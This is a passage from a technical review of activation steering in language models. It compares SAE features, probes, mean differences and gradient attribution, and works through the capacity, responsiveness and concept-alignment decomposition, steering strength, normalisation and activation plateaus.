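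The concepts came from SAE labels, which another language model wrote from the text that activated each feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often describe particular words rather than broader ideas, and that this partly explains the poor SAE results. The labels also describe what activates a feature rather than what it makes the model write. For a feature like "primary", the benchmark therefore tests whether amplifying the feature produces the concept it detects, which is unlikely.

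Later studies, including Sadeghi and Becker's, have built on these results. Arad and colleagues reran the SAE steering test on Gemma-2-9B to see whether better feature selection would help.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
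| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with the scores that Wu and colleagues reported. When they ran the unfiltered features themselves, they got higher scores than Wu and colleagues had, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because scores from a language-model judge are unstable. Compared with that run, filtering improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, which may be easier, while the other methods' averages cover all 500 concepts. Prompting still scored about twice as high as the filtered features.

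### What the output score misses

The output score is biased towards features in late layers. A late feature's write vector passes through few remaining layers, so the logit lens shows its effect fairly accurately. A feature in a middle layer may change the output through several later computations and promote tokens that the logit lens does not list. Such a feature gets a low score even if it would steer well.

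The score also depends on particular tokens. A concept like "hair" has an obvious list of words, but honesty and sycophancy can be expressed in almost any words. AxBench doesn't test this limitation well, because many of its concepts are also tied to particular words.

Some features mainly affect where attention heads get information from. At each token position a head computes a query and a key, and the match between one position's query and another's key determines how much information the head moves between them. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to find features that strongly change queries or keys in the next layer, then ablated them and measured the change in attention. Ablating the features that affect queries typically changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating a matched feature. For the features that affect keys, the ratio was 9 to 37. Such a feature can be important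 even if it doesn't match any recognisable set of tokens.

Using a single neutral prompt is another weakness, because a feature that affects refusals only when the user has made a harmful request may do nothing after "In my experience,". The method is also slow. Arad and colleagues needed about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 27 hours. Attribution, which uses the model's gradient to predict a feature's effect, doesn't need a token list. One backward pass per prompt predicts the effect of every feature on any one output that researchers can write as a differentiable number.

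### Why activation statistics cannot determine an effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares attribution with the statistics that researchers normally use to find features. One of these is FDFI, a feature-importance method that ranks features by how their values relate to the model's output across prompts and accounts for dependence between features.

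In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first raised this only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the vector removed was only a quarter as long. The gradient predicted both results well. In standardised units of log-probability, it predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

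Their proof explains why no statistic of this kind can be reliable in general. The earlier toy model, with two identical copies of a concept and an output of $y = 3h_1$, shows the idea. Someone who records only activations and outputs will see that $h_1 = h_2$ and that $y$ is three times either one. Three different rules fit these records perfectly:

| Rule for the output | Effect of raising $h_1$ by 1 |
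|---|---|
| $y = 3h_1$ | 3 |
| $y = 1.5h_1 + 1.5h_2$ | 1.5 |
| $y = 3h_2$ | 0 |

Correlations, mean differences and probe weights are all calculated from the same records, so they are the same under all three rules and can't be used to determine which effect is correct.

The general argument works the same way. Let $F$ be the rule that turns activations into an output, let $x_1$ be one observed activation, and let $\zeta$ be a vector perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. Now define a second rule:

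$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero on every observed activation, so the two rules give the same outputs there. But if an intervention adds $u$ to the activation, its effects under the two rules differ by $u^\top \zeta$. If any part of $u$ lies outside the range of observed differences, we can choose $\zeta$ to make this difference as large as we like, in either direction.

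The proof assumes that the observer knows very little about the form of $F$, and it does not apply if ordinary activations vary in every direction that the intervention changes. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the activations varied far too little for this exception to apply. The researchers compared prompts within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No test group had more than eleven prompts, so its activations could differ along at most ten independent directions, out of the hundreds or thousands in each model's activations. Nearly all of the steering vector typically lay outside those directions. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more of them. An observer with access to the weights can compute the gradient instead of guessing, since it measures the model's sensitivity in every direction.

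### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

To see how far statistics and interventions differ in size, Guo and colleagues turned a probe into a prediction. They fitted a straight line relating the output to a feature's score across prompts, then multiplied its slope by the average change in the score that the intervention causes. They call the result the probe-implied change, $\rho$. The attribution, $\alpha$, is the average over prompts of the change $\Delta(h)$ multiplied by the gradient at that prompt:

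$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\right]$$

The difference $\rho - \alpha$ is exactly the sum of three parts. The first comes from curvature, since the slope of a line through several prompts can differ from the model's local slope at each one. The second comes from correlated coordinates, whose effects are included in the probe's estimate for the feature even though the intervention doesn't change them. The third arises if the size of the intervention varies with the model's sensitivity, as it does in ablation, which changes an activation most where the feature is most active. In steering, the added vector is the same on every prompt, so the third part is zero.

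Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The actual change in the last column follows from the rule for the output.

| Source of error | Output | Observed values | Intervention | Probe predicts | Gradient predicts | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | $x^3$ | $-1$ and $1$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Correlated coordinates | $x_2$ | $x_1 = x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
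| Intervention varies with sensitivity | $x^2/4$ | $0$ and $2$ | set to 0 | $-0.5$ | $-1$ | $-0.5$ |

In the last row, the probe is right, but the gradient prediction is twice as large as it should be because the output is steeper at 2, where the ablation starts, than it is on average between 0 and 2. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether attribution works for a full ablation.

### Testing the gradient's predictions

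Guo and colleagues tested both predictions in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as naming capitals, copying patterns and simple arithmetic. They ablated one feature at a time, across about 43,000 prompt-feature pairs. Among ablations that changed the output at all, the gradient prediction had the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe-based prediction.

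The probe scored below chance mainly because of how Guo and colleagues counted. Their probe read only the last token of the prompt, while the ablation also acted on earlier tokens. When a feature was inactive at the last token, the probe predicted no change, and they counted that as a wrong sign. Probes that averaged over the prompt rarely had this problem, but their predictions still differed in sign from the attribution for 16% to 54% of features. The gradient predicted the sign of a change more reliably than its size. Its predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but at only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models.

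How well attribution predicts the effect of steering depends on the steering strength. Guo and colleagues took the features with the largest probe slopes and pushed activations a small distance along their directions. The probe overestimated the effect by a factor of roughly 130 to 400, while the attribution was almost exactly right, as expected of a gradient over a small step. The attribution still had the correct sign for at least 93% of features when the push equalled the feature's highest observed value. At five times that strength, its prediction was off by more than half for most features that FDFI had selected.

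The same limit applies to choosing features. Guo and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and task to see how often each method picked the feature with the largest steering effect per unit of intervention strength.

| Method | Very small push | Push equal to the highest observed value | Five times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe slope | 2 | 1 | 3 |
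| Random choice (expected) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

They also used each method to select sets of up to ten features and ablated each set on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe slope in all 28 combinations, and larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23. Their average advantage over FDFI was not statistically significant. Adding up the predictions for single features can also fail to predict their joint effect. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, ablating ten features together made "Italian" less likely, although the gradient had predicted an increase.

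These comparisons measure how much the probability of the answer changes, and a larger change is not necessarily better. A feature can have a large attribution because it affects many outputs at once.

### The same feature in different contexts

An average attribution can hide effects that vary from prompt to prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this variation in Gemma-2-2B by ablating the same feature in up to 64 contexts. Each ablation gives a vector $\Delta_c$ of changes in the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary. To measure how consistent a feature's effects are, they took the average cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of $n$ contexts:

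$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} \cos(\Delta_c, \Delta_{c'})$$

A $C$ near 1 means the feature changes the logits in the same direction every time. When $C$ was low, they tested for other patterns, such as changes confined to a few shared directions.

They expected the answer to depend on a feature's role. Some features are *value-like* and carry fixed information, such as which country a city is in. Others are *pointer-like* and support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. A copying feature should raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects would have little in common even if it performed the same operation each time.

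To find value-like features, Hoang and colleagues searched for features that could change which country the model said a city was in. To find pointer-like features, they used tasks such as copying, translation and following made-up rules, and kept features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts for a task. They did this for three types of SAE.

| Features | Number analysed | One consistent direction | A few shared directions | No clear pattern |
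|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 233 |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 |

The few value-like features missing from the table had effects that reversed direction between contexts or fell into separate groups. As expected, value-like features had structured effects more often than pointer-like ones, but effects in a single consistent direction were very rare for both types.

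The model still relied on the pointer-like features. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to certain trigger words, and the model had to give the right label for a new list of words. Ablating nine features of the TopK SAE together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on questions the model had answered correctly. Ablating nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. A set of features can therefore be essential to a task even if few of them push the output in a fixed direction.

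This is a strict test of consistency because it compares changes across the whole vocabulary. Suppose ablating a feature always lowers the logit difference of interest by the same amount, but changes unrelated logits differently in each context. If the unrelated changes are twice as large as the intended one and perpendicular to each other, the cosine similarity between two contexts is only $1/(1 + 2^2) = 0.2$. The feature would fail the test even though its effect on the chosen behaviour never varied. So the rarity of consistent directions is better evidence that features have unpredictable side effects than that they cannot steer a particular behaviour.

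All the features also came from layer 12 of 26, close to the middle layers where Arad and colleagues found low output scores. Late features such as "hair" may be more consistent, but Hoang and colleagues did not test late features, and they ablated features rather than amplifying them. The gradient gives a separate prediction for each prompt, so it can be used to check, with little compute, whether a feature is likely to affect a specific behaviour consistently. If the sign of the prediction changes between prompts, adding the same multiple of the feature's direction on every prompt will probably push some answers the wrong way.

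## How later layers pass on or ignore a change

An attribution predicts how much a push will change the output on a given prompt, but it is a single number, so it doesn't explain why a push fails. Later layers may ignore the direction, the prompt may leave the concept almost no chance of appearing, or the push may favour the wrong words. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) separates these causes by writing the attribution as a product of three factors.

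### The change in probability as a covariance

Shafran and Geva represent a concept by a list of tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let $r_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is on the list and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model's next token is $i$. The probability that the next token expresses the concept is $P_c = \sum_i r_i p_i$.

Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the logits by about $\Delta z \approx \alpha J v$ if the push is small. The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, holds the slope of every logit with respect to every number in the activation, so it includes everything that later layers do with the change. The softmax then turns the changes in logits into changes in probability:

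$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big)$$

A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, and the average gives likely tokens more weight. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

$$\Delta P_c \approx \sum_i p_i r_i\,\Delta z_i - \Big(\sum_i p_i r_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big) = \mathrm{Cov}_p(r, \Delta z),$$

which is the covariance, weighted by the model's own probabilities, between being a concept token and gaining logit. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

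$$\Delta P_c \approx \alpha \cdot \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \cdot \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \cdot \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{concept alignment}}.$$

*Capacity* is how much a push along $v$ changes the output, regardless of which tokens become more likely. *Responsiveness* is how readily the concept's probability, $P_c$, changes in a given context. It equals $\sqrt{P_c(1-P_c)}$, which is largest when $P_c$ is one half and small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. *Concept alignment* runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over the others. Shafran and Geva call it "alignment", but it is unrelated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

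Suppose a model can produce only three tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third expresses the concept. The table starts from the change in logits after the push has passed through the later layers. Capacity here is the standard deviation of that change.

| Concept token starts at | Change in the three logits | Capacity | Responsiveness | Concept alignment | Predicted change in $P_c$ |
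|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.07 |
| 0.1 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.30 | undefined | 0 |
| 0.001 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.001 |

Raising the concept token's logit by 1 adds $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ to its probability. Raising the first token's logit by 1 lowers the concept token's probability by $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Raising all three logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the concept token's probability starts at 0.001, the same push on its logit adds only about 0.001. Capacity is also low then, because the push acts on a token the model almost never picks, so the factors can be low at the same time.

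### Capacity

Squared capacity can be written as $v^\top G v$, where

$$G = J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big) J.$$

The same matrix predicts the total change in the output, since a small push causes a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top G v$. The second copy in the earlier toy model has zero capacity because the output does not depend on it, even though a probe can read it perfectly.

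Shafran and Geva tested this prediction in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They pushed activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the predicted KL divergence closely matched the measured one, both for the next token and for tokens up to 16 positions later. A random direction consists mostly of components that the model is insensitive to, so the test gives less evidence about strong pushes along directions that do affect its output.

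The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $G$ show how the model's sensitivity is spread over directions. Shafran and Geva summarise them by an effective number of directions, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, which is 10 if ten directions matter equally and the rest not at all. The median effective number was 23 to 47, depending on the model, or 0.7% to 1.2% of an activation's dimensions. It was 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones. The sensitive directions changed with the context.

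*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derived the same matrix a few months earlier and also found that sensitivity was concentrated in few directions. It used a different measure of the effective number of directions, which came to 2% to 17% of the dimensions in GPT-2 Small. In two models with 8 billion parameters, it found only three to six directions, about 0.1% of the dimensions, but it kept just the 50 strongest directions, which limited how high the count could go.

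Concept directions lie mostly outside this sensitive part of activation space. Shafran and Geva computed a mean difference and trained a probe for each of 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than probes and 90% more than random directions. If sensitivity were spread evenly over 30 of 4,000 dimensions, a direction within those 30 would have about 11.5 times the capacity of a random one, because $\sqrt{4000/30} \approx 11.5$, compared with 1.9 times for a mean difference. By this rough estimate, only about 3% of a mean difference's squared length lies in those 30 dimensions. Its advantage over the probe still fits the earlier finding that it usually steers better.

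Low capacity could mean either that later layers cancel a change or that they never use it. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes what looks like cancellation. Steering along a probe's weights at a single layer shifted the probe's reading there, but the shift disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour didn't change. Steering a range of layers did affect the output. The paper attributes the disappearance to self-repair, meaning that later layers undo the change.

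Even a vector that successfully steers the model may need to stay in the residual stream through many layers. Shih and colleagues added function vectors at their usual early layer, then subtracted the same vector at a later one. If the model had quickly converted the vector into a representation of its own, the effect would have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect survived only if the subtraction came at layer 22 or later of 28 in Qwen, or layer 18 or later of 32 in Llama.

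### Responsiveness

A token's probability is hard to raise when it starts low, because the softmax is exponential. If the other logits stay the same, raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 takes a logit increase of 0.8, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.101 takes an increase of 4.7.

To see how this limits steering, Shafran and Geva recorded which tokens gained probability as they increased the steering strength. They measured fluency as AxBench does, but on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest strengths that kept average fluency at 0.8 or above, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were in the top 2.5% before steering. Random directions showed the same pattern as mean differences, so the limit seems to come from the context rather than the direction. In Llama and Mistral, much more probability went to other tokens once fluency fell below 0.6. In Gemma and Qwen, most of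 the added probability stayed within the top 2.5% even at high strengths.

Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the top 2.5% includes about 3,200 of them, and on most prompts these already have nearly all the probability. The result therefore suggests that fluent steering seldom produces wholly unexpected words, but steering may still make an unlikely word likely.

### Concept alignment, and how a push can backfire

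Because $r_i$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance also has a simpler form:

$$\Delta P_c \approx P_c(1-P_c)\big(\overline{\Delta z}_{\text{concept}} - \overline{\Delta z}_{\text{other}}\big)$$

The two averages are the mean changes in logit among the concept's tokens and among all other tokens, weighted by probability. A push that raises the concept's logits can still make the concept less likely if it raises the logits of other likely tokens more. In the three-token example, suppose a push raises the concept token's logit by 1 and the first token's by 2. The other tokens then gain 1.56 on average, and the concept's probability falls by about $0.09 \times 0.56 = 0.05$. A list of the tokens that the push promotes would still include the concept token.

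*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a similar rule, based on 24 groups of concepts. Mean differences shift probability towards the target token when they line up with that token in the model's output weights, but have unpredictable effects when they point at unrelated tokens.

Whether a direction favours the concept also depends on the prompt. For each of eight neutral texts per concept, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction with the highest concept alignment at several token positions. Up to scale, it is

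$$v^* \propto (G + \lambda I)^{-1} J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)\, r,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers they were more alike, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. Using one context's best direction in another gave less than 10% of the concept alignment of the second context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

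These figures probably make concepts look less consistent than they are. Each direction was the best possible for one context, so it could depend on details specific to that context. A mean difference averages over many examples, which may cancel such details and keep what the contexts share. But earlier evidence also suggests that effects depend strongly on context, both for the SAE features that Hoang and colleagues ablated and for stimulation of a monkey's motion area.

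Even within one prompt, an earlier position can be a better place to push than the last one. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and calculated how pushing along the mean difference for "green" at each position would affect the final prediction. The last position had the highest capacity, but its concept alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", seven positions earlier. The predicted effect of pushing at "green" was therefore 3.2 times that of pushing at the last position. Responsiveness couldn't explain the difference, because the final prediction was the same in every case.

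### When one factor is low

Shafran and Geva then checked whether the factors predict the effects of actual pushes. In 16,000 web-text passages of 256 tokens, they pushed along each concept's mean difference at one of the last eight positions and measured the change in the concept's probability at the last position. For each model, layer and concept, they labelled the top quarter of cases on each factor as high and the bottom quarter as low, then compared the eight combinations of high and low.

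| Factors | Effect on the concept's probability |
|---|---|
| All three high | largest increase |
| Only capacity low | 84% smaller |
| Only responsiveness low | 95% smaller |
| Only concept alignment low | can reverse, making the concept less likely |
| All three low | close to zero |

Depending on the model, 26% to 31% of the retained cases had exactly one low factor, so this is a common problem.

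This result is partly arithmetic, because the first-order prediction is the product of the three factors. If that prediction is reasonably accurate, a low factor must go with a small effect. The experiment adds evidence that the prediction holds for pushes of a practical size. The 84% and 95% depend on how widely each factor varies in web text, so they don't show that responsiveness matters more than capacity in general.

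### Causal probes

If probes steer badly because much of their length lies in directions to which the model is insensitive, restricting them to sensitive directions should help. Shafran and Geva averaged $G$ over their training examples, counting effects on the next token and up to seven later ones. They then trained a linear probe, which they call a *causal probe*, that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average sensitivity.

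To compare steering methods, the researchers generated up to 50 tokens from each of 16 neutral openings. They scored the texts much as AxBench does, but only for the concept and fluency, and used separate openings to choose each method's steering strength. The median steering score was 17% to 118% higher than with ordinary probes, mostly because the texts expressed the concept more clearly. Detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

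| Model | Effective number of sensitive directions | Gain in steering over ordinary probes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 17% |

The two models with the fewest sensitive directions gained most from causal probes. This would make sense if more of the length of their ordinary probes lay in directions that later layers largely ignore, but four models are too few to establish a pattern. Causal probes often did no better than the mean difference, which needs no Jacobian. Causal probes are most useful to someone who wants one direction for both detection and steering.

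It isn't clear why probes trained within the sensitive directions steer better than ordinary probes. In the linear theory, a component that later layers ignore is harmless. Removing it and scaling the rest back up to unit length has the same effect as raising the strength, which Shafran and Geva had already tuned for ordinary probes. The ignored component may become harmful at the high strengths that ordinary probes need. Training within the sensitive directions may also align the probe better with the concept. The published comparison doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

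### High capacity also means large side effects

Capacity measures how much the whole output changes, including the parts that nobody wanted to change. Suppose a researcher allows a total KL divergence of $D$. Since $D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 \sigma_p(Jv)^2$, the largest permitted strength is $\alpha = \sqrt{2D}/\sigma_p(Jv)$. Substituting this into the three-factor formula gives

$$\Delta P_c \approx \sqrt{2D}\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv).$$

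For small pushes with a fixed budget on one prompt, the only property of the direction that matters is its concept alignment. Capacity cancels out because a direction with twice the capacity reaches the limit at half the strength and achieves no more. High capacity still helps in practice because it allows a weaker push, and large pushes cause other problems.

Wang and colleagues set out to limit side effects, and their method looks like the opposite of a causal probe. Let $q$ be the gradient of a concept score with respect to the activation. The push that raises the score by a given amount with the least KL divergence is proportional to $G^{-1}q$, so it puts more weight on directions where the model is less sensitive. At the last layer, this is the dual steering of Park, Nief and colleagues, and the Jacobian extends it to earlier layers.

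Wang and colleagues tested their method on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". They steered until the new form had a fixed share of the probability, then measured the KL divergence among all unrelated tokens. Steering by mean difference typically caused 1.4 times as much divergence as their method in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times as much in Qwen3-8B. To isolate the contribution of $G$, they also ran their method without it.

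| Model | Median side effects without $G$, relative to the full method |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.30 |
| Llama-3-8B, early and middle layers | 1.79 |
| Qwen3-8B, early and middle layers | 2.45 |

About three-quarters of the way through the two larger models, including $G$ no longer made a significant difference. The comparisons also leave out cases where either method failed to reach the target.

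### Where the theory stops applying

All three factors come from slopes at the current activation, so the theory is exact only for very small pushes. In the three-token example, raising the concept token's logit by 1 increases its probability by 0.13, rather than the 0.09 predicted from the slope. Raising the first token's logit by 1 lowers the concept token's probability by 0.05, rather than the predicted 0.07. The slopes of later layers also change as the push grows.

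Shih and colleagues tried to measure how much of a function vector's effect the gradient explains. They removed from each vector the component that, according to the gradient, should change the answer. The effect barely changed, going from 0.544 to 0.545 of the reference effect in Qwen and from 0.824 to 0.796 in Llama. If this is right, the gradient explains almost none of the vectors' effect, which is plausible given how much larger they are than natural changes. But rounding errors exceeded a limit they had set in advance, so Shih and colleagues treat the test as inconclusive.

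The calculated best direction may remain accurate over longer steps than the predicted size of the effect does. Wang and colleagues calculated the longest step for which the formula for the KL divergence is guaranteed to hold. They then took steps that were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer in small artificial models, and the calculated direction still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the true optimum. Those models were simple enough to solve exactly, and a real transformer may be more nonlinear.

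The token lists are a separate weakness. Shafran and Geva put a token on a concept's list if it appeared in the training sentences written to express the concept and never in the neutral ones. With only a few hundred short sentences of each kind, the list will include words that turned up by chance and leave out common words that help to express the concept. This affects the measurements of responsiveness and concept alignment, but not the causal-probe results, because a language model judged the text for those.

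As with the output score for SAE features, token lists work poorly for honesty and sycophancy. The covariance formula allows any score for each possible next token, so a researcher could use the difference between a true and a false answer to one question, but the score would have to change for each question.

Long answers are harder still. Shafran and Geva add up the effects of a push on each of the next few predictions, but they hold the intervening text fixed while they calculate the slopes. This leaves out any effect the push has by changing what the model writes. For example, if a push makes the model begin with "I can't help", the refusal that follows comes largely from those words, so it isn't counted as an effect of the push.

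Recalculating as the text grows avoids part of the problem. In another test, Shafran and Geva computed the product of the three factors for every earlier position before generating each token, then steered only the quarter of positions where it was highest. Compared with steering a random quarter, this raised the score in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. Steering the quarter with the lowest values reduced the score by 16%. The answers were again only 50 tokens long, and the positions were chosen by considering only the next token, so the method could miss positions where steering would help only several sentences later.

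## How intervention strength and unusual internal states limit steering

Gradients predict the effect of very small interventions, but steering usually needs larger ones, whose effects rarely grow in proportion to their strength. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, amplified SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B at several strengths. The unsteered model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Amplifying a tennis feature changed the answer to soccer at strength 1 and tennis at strength 2. Amplifying a feature for the health effects of coffee changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee at strength 5. At strengths 6 and 8 the model named hot tea before coffee, and at 8 it also started making grammatical errors.

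Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to show how steering can go wrong, and they used a single random seed, so the shifts to soccer and tea may be due to chance. But the overall sequence is typical. Weak steering has no visible effect, stronger steering has the intended effect, and very strong steering ruins the text.

### From no visible effect to repetition

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain much of this sequence with a simplified model in which the steered activation goes straight to the output matrix. Each token's logit then changes in proportion to the steering strength $\alpha$. If token $i$ starts with probability $p_i$ and gains $m_i$ in logit per unit of strength, then

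$$p_i(\alpha) = \frac{p_i\, e^{\alpha m_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\alpha m_j}}.$$

As with small pushes, a token gains probability only while its $m_i$ is above the probability-weighted average. That average rises with $\alpha$, because tokens with high $m_i$ take a growing share of the probability. So every token except those with the highest $m_i$ eventually loses probability, even if it expresses the concept.

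In the following invented example, "cheerful" and "joy" both express the concept, but the push favours "joy" more.

| Strength | Other words ($m = 0$) | "cheerful" ($m = 1$) | "joy" ($m = 2$) | Concept in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 96.9% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 62.9% | 11.5% | 25.6% | 37.1% |
| 4 | 22.2% | 11.0% | 66.8% | 77.8% |
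| 6 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |

Steering at strength 1 makes the concept three times as likely, but a reader would probably not notice. At strength 3, joyful words are common, but the model still uses other words. At strength 6, it writes "joy" almost every time.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on 11 language models and 12 concepts. As steering strength increased, the probabilities of most concept tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. The share of answers that expressed the concept, as judged by another language model, mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely next token, and the text became incoherent before the concept dominated it.

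They also measured how well the steered models predicted ordinary web text. When $\alpha$ was near zero, the loss grew with the square of $\alpha$, in line with the theory. The effect on the concept is at first proportional to $\alpha$, so doubling a small $\alpha$ roughly doubles that effect and quadruples the increase in loss.

In longer answers, stronger steering can weaken the intended effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 and found that most personality traits were expressed most clearly at low to moderate strength and less clearly beyond that. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range, though a few style or formatting traits benefited from stronger steering. The decline probably doesn't contradict the S-shaped curve, since a judge may not recognise a personality in text that has stopped making sense. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse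 Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. The output kept matching the intended type more closely as strength increased, but fluency fell at high strengths.

The choice of measurement also affects whether a weak intervention appears to have an effect. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested concept vectors for 53 concepts in two R1-Qwen models. After steering, the researchers ran each text back through the unsteered model and projected the activations onto the concept vector. The projection moved in the intended direction for 48 concepts in the 32-billion-parameter model and for 36 in the 7-billion-parameter one. Counting how often the concept's name appeared would have missed the effect in the smaller model, where the name appeared at most once in 10,000 words with or without steering.

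### How normalisation erases the prompt

The simplified model leaves out normalisation, which real transformers apply before each module and again before the output matrix. Normalisation rescales an activation to a standard size, so only its direction matters. Let $R(\alpha)$ be the change that steering causes in everything later layers add. The final logits are

$$z(\alpha) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_L + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big).$$

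Later modules receive normalised inputs, so $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded as $\alpha$ increases, while $\alpha v$ grows without limit. The logits therefore approach $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

Suppose an activation has length 100 and $v$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. After adding $\alpha v$ and normalising, the component in the original direction is 99.5% of the total length when $\alpha$ is 10, 71% when it is 100 and 10% when it is 1,000. So the same $\alpha$ can be weak in a layer with long activations and overwhelming in a layer with short ones.

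When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered at strength 200, the most likely next words for the concept "joy" included "happiness" and "laughter", and those for "lying" included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". Repeating a word like "thieves" is not lying, so for a behaviour like this, very strong steering may produce words associated with the behaviour instead of the behaviour itself.

### Regions that absorb small pushes

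Weak pushes can also fail because the model is unusually insensitive around the activations it normally produces. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts and recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ at the last token after the first layer. They then replaced $A$ with points on the line between the two and measured how far the final activation $F$ moved:

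$$d(t) = \big\lVert F(A) - F\big(A + t(B - A)\big) \big\rVert, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

For unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed nearly constant at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. Researchers call the flat stretches *activation plateaus*. In OLMo and Qwen2 models, the jump became sharper with model size and with training, and untrained networks showed no jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama, but not in Gemma.

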